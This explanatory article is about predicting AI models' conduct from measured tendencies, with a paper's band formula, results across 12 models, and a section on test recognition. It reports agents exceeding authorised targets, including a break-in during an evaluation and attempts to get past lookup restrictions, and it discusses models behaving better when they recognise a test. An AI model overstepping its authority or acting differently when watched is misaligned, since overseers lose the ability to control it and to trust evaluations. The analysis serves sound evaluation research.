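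The paper therefore gives each task an ideal band, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, in place of a single difficulty. If *θ* is the strength of the model's tendency, its chance of success is:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{\sigma\big(k(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(k(u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(kr)^2}$$

The first factor in the numerator is low when the tendency is too weak, and the second is low when it is too strong. The denominator, in which *r* is half the width of the band, makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope *k* is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near one half at their limits.

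In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15 compared with $10 and $5. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1, where negative values mean the model seeks risk. With a basic slope of 1, which the formula raises to 1.65 for this band, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly. That chance falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2, where the model is too cautious, and it is also 17% at −4, where the model is too reckless.

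How strong a preference can be before it causes a wrong choice depends on the gap between the options, even when the kind of choice is the same. Suppose a model that prefers red has to pick whichever of two pots has more money, and the red pot contains $100. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot contains $101, but the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly if the blue pot contains $200.

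The researchers measured four tendencies in 12 models: colour preference, risk aversion, sociability, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 questions for each tendency, easy enough that models would seldom make mistakes through lack of ability, and GPT-4.1 rated each question's ideal band. They then tried to shift each tendency with instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. For most models and tendencies, the measured strength followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Because the system prompt is part of the harness, a tendency measured with one harness may not hold with another.

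The prediction test used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text. A model had to answer the answerable questions and say that the others were unanswerable. With a neutral system prompt, assessors given the 18 ADeLe demand levels had an average AUROC of 0.673. Adding each question's band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised it to 0.689, and adding all four tendencies raised it to 0.693. The last increase may be due to chance, since two of the four tendencies, colour preference and sociability, have no obvious connection with these questions.

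The gain was less consistent on six existing benchmarks that weren't designed to test a tendency. On random questions, the bands raised AUROC by 0.0015, which was indistinguishable from zero. With a whole benchmark withheld, a test that better resembles use on new tasks, they raised it by a small amount, 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. All of these tests measured correct answers rather than harmful actions. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they left this for later work.

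An agent's conduct can vary with its effort setting. In the restricted environment of the SWE-bench Pro runs, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of the problems at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, although the restrictions blocked every attempt. Predicting such conduct requires the effort setting as much as predicting success does. It also requires information about what the user permits, since looking up an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary work.

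### When a model recognises a test

Developers usually estimate an agent's conduct from tests before they release it. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

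These rates come from one kind of test, and they apply to deployment only if the model behaves the same way there. A model may recognise a test from an artificial task, an empty file system or a company that doesn't exist. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, the results mostly reflect that careful behaviour. Astra's 0% could then reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

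Test runs can provide much less evidence about real work when the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model never exceeds its authority in 100 test runs. If it took all of them for real work, it probably exceeds its authority in less than 3% of real work, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Now suppose it recognised 90 of the runs as tests and would behave well in any test it recognises. Only the other ten runs are then evidence about real work, and the upper limit rises to 26%. If it recognised all 100, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real.

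A rate above zero can mislead in the same way. If GPT-5.6 Sol had recognised a quarter of its tests and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the remaining runs would have been 64%, not 48%. A test could also overstate the danger, because a model might misbehave more often if it concludes that the target is fake and no one can be harmed.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested is therefore a context feature, like the user's expertise or the token budget, but nobody can set it directly and it is hard to measure. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also ask the model to sort records of tests from records of real work, but being able to tell them apart when asked doesn't show that it does so during a task.

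As with groups of users, testing an assessor on randomly withheld runs would not reveal the problem. A better check is to compare its predictions with what happened in withheld sessions from real use. For rare and serious violations, this requires a very large number of sessions, which the developer gets only after releasing the model. Before release, evaluators can replay tasks from real work with the same tools, permissions and safeguards as the product, and compare how the model behaves there and in more artificial tests.
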